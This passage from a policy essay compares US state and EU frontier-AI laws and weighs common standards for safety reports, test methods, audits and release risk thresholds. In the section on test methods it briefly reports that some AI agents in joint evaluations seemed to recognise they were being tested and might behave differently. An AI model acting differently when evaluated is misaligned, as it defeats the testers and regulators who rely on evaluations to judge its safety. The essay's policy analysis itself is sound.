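Lawyers disagree about how well this worked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard, while Skadden describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The main duties match, but the wording differs slightly. In California, giving a model to an outside party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is "developing or evaluating" it. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that the state Senate passed, the exception covers "researching, developing, or evaluating". A company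 that lends a new model to a university for basic research on how it works might therefore have to publish a report in California but not in Illinois. Whistleblower rules differ more. Davis Wright Tremaine found none in New York's act, while Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the employee who reported a problem.

Copying also spreads a law's omissions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the legislature removed the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement now depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York copied the text without audits, and Illinois had to write its own audit requirement. Copying also works best between legislatures with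 similar legal systems. The EU could not copy a Californian statute into the AI Act, though it could cite the same test standard.

### The case for a common standard

Peter Cihon, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that international standards could spread good safety practice among AI developers and help rival companies and states trust each other. He expected customers and trade rules to push companies towards ISO and IEC standards even without a new treaty. The trade rules are weaker than they might seem, because the WTO duty to use international standards covers goods, and developers mostly sell access to their models as an online service.

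The International Chamber of Commerce argues that standards usually provide a common approach where laws differ, and it wants governments to cite them or accept conformity with them as sufficient. That would save its members money, but the Chamber acknowledges that standards often arise from developers' needs instead of regulators', that drafting is slow, and that some participants use it to advance their own policy or trade interests. It also accepts that standards cannot replace governments.

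In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a machine-readable label to every AI system. Laws would define what is acceptable, and the label would contain the evidence in a form that any regulator's software could read. They hope that large buyers will demand the label, as the American government demanded lists of the components in software it buys. The card networks' success with PCI DSS supports that part of the plan.

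Their main precedent is less convincing. They credit ISO 27001, the information security standard, with making the GDPR workable, yet an ISO security certificate has never counted as GDPR certification. The proposed label covers bias, energy use and the origin of data, but a label for frontier models would need to report on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are much harder to measure.

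*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, looks for lessons in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. It recommends agreeing on definitions and measurements early and building trust through verification. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (2025), by the same authors, suggests that governments write standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 into national law, as Europe does with harmonised standards. But the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for its own quality management rules.

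### The case against, and some replies

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of its rule-making in practice. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have built on this, arguing that how much unfairness or danger people should accept is a question of values that a technical committee has no mandate to answer. For example, a standard might let a company release a model if the model raised a novice's chance of making a pathogen by less than one percentage point. The committee that wrote the standard would be deciding how much danger to accept for everyone the pathogen could reach.

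To avoid this problem, Laux and his co-authors also suggest that standards could require companies to run tests and disclose the results, but leave accountable people to decide what is acceptable. This answers the objection for thresholds. Choosing what to test is also a value judgement, as the American states' omission of manipulation shows, but outsiders can see and challenge that choice.

Another objection is that the tests are not ready. A standard that fixed today's methods could allow a dangerous model to be certified as safe, and companies would have an incentive to train their models to pass. The joint exercises support this worry much more for tests of agents than for question sets. Committees could respond by standardising how testers document their work, which would stay useful as tests change. The committees would still have to work faster than usual. The network took twenty months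 from its first exercise to agree on guidance for the easiest kind of test.

Large companies could also shape the text to suit themselves. Only a few have built frontier models, so a committee would need their staff. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that incumbents can capture standards and make compliance too expensive for rivals, and they call for open drafting and free tools. The danger is smaller in this field because public institutes now have their own testing expertise and wrote the network's guidance, and because the American laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. But capture could still produce a standard that is too lenient on the companies it covers, and lower costs for small firms would not prevent that.

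Rival powers may write separate standards, as the EU and China are already doing. NIST (2026) reported that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, alongside good measurement science. Rivalry has not stopped all technical cooperation, since the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. The outcome may resemble that of the Common Criteria for computer security, where China and Russia adopted versions of the text but stayed outside the arrangement for recognising certificates.

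These objections apply more to some parts of a standard than to others. A committee that agrees on the fields of an incident reporting form decides much less than one that agrees on when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Terms and report formats

Shared formats for AI safety reports would resemble Global Privacy Control and the 3-D Secure payment protocol. Both send the same message in places with different laws, and its effect depends on the local law. California already allows developers to publish their required disclosures inside a longer document, such as the model card many companies release anyway. One report could therefore contain the release date, languages and intended uses that California requires, along with an assessment of manipulation for the EU. The EU version could include confidential details that the public one omits.

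A common form might include the questions the European Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents the companies had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. A form with those fields would save the Commission and the companies a round of letters.

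Agreeing on definitions is harder than agreeing on the fields in a report, because whether a company must report at all depends on what counts as "deployment" or a "serious incident". A committee could define neutral terms, such as "model weights left the developer's control", and each jurisdiction could attach its own legal duties to them. A shared format also does not ensure that the contents are true, as the invalid P3P privacy policies showed.

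### Test methods

The closest parallel for test methods is the Common Criteria arrangement, whose members accept each other's simpler security evaluations but require agreed tests for deeper ones. The joint AI exercises showed a similar divide. The teams' mathematics scores were within two points of each other after they compared code, but even trained people disagreed when judging an agent's behaviour.

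Governments could start by accepting each other's results for automated question sets under agreed scoring rules, then add one type of agent test at a time. This method would have an immediate legal use in Europe. NAAIMES notes that the EU code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are sound and hold outside the test.

The comparison has limits because an AI agent, unlike a firewall, may recognise an evaluation and behave differently, and some of the agents did seem to recognise one. Testers also cannot publish everything. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold material on weapons and ways to defeat safeguards. The most important AI tests may remain comparable only among a few trusted countries, as with attacks on chips.

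### Audits of developers

An audit that several governments accept would resemble the single audit for medical devices. The medical device programme had ISO 13485 as its common core, regulators assessed the auditors together, and one country, Canada, made the audit compulsory. Illinois could take Canada's role, since its yearly audits begin in January 2028 and the largest developers are unlikely to stop operating in the state.

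The other two conditions are missing. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows the state's law and the framework it wrote for itself, so two developers could both pass even if one accepts far more risk. No group of regulators yet observes the auditors' work, and the failed 1998 device agreement between the EU and the United States shows how hard it is for a regulator to rely on assessors it has not examined.

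There is demand for outside checks in Europe too. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. If the AI Office and the Illinois authorities agreed on a manual with a shared core and separate columns for each law, one audit team could collect evidence for both, and each authority would still draw its own conclusion. The device programme took seven years to get from the first proposal in 2012 to Canada's requirement, and it started from a standard that manufacturers already used.

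### The level of risk that blocks a release

The closest precedent for a common limit on risk is the dispute over transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. That dispute was also about how much protection a society requires, and better company standards could not settle it.

Current laws mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California requires them to describe their thresholds and review their safeguards before release, but does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The version of New York's act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text that replaced it, based on California's law, has no such ban. In the EU, developers set the criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can order a model off the market.

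A developer could obey even very different limits, because no law requires it to release a model. It could follow the strictest limit everywhere or withhold the model from the countries with the strictest limits. Withholding works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for an open model, because anyone can copy the weights once the company has published them in one country. The most lenient government would then in effect decide for all the others. A standard cannot prevent this, but an agreement between governments might. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the American elections, and that the open letter supports the international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

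Governments can set a numerical limit and leave a technical system to measure whether it is met. European payment law, for example, lets a provider skip two-factor authentication only if its fraud rate stays within a set maximum. Legislators could choose that figure because banks count fraud across millions of payments. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a government that set a limit now would have to base it on test scores and expert judgement about what they mean.
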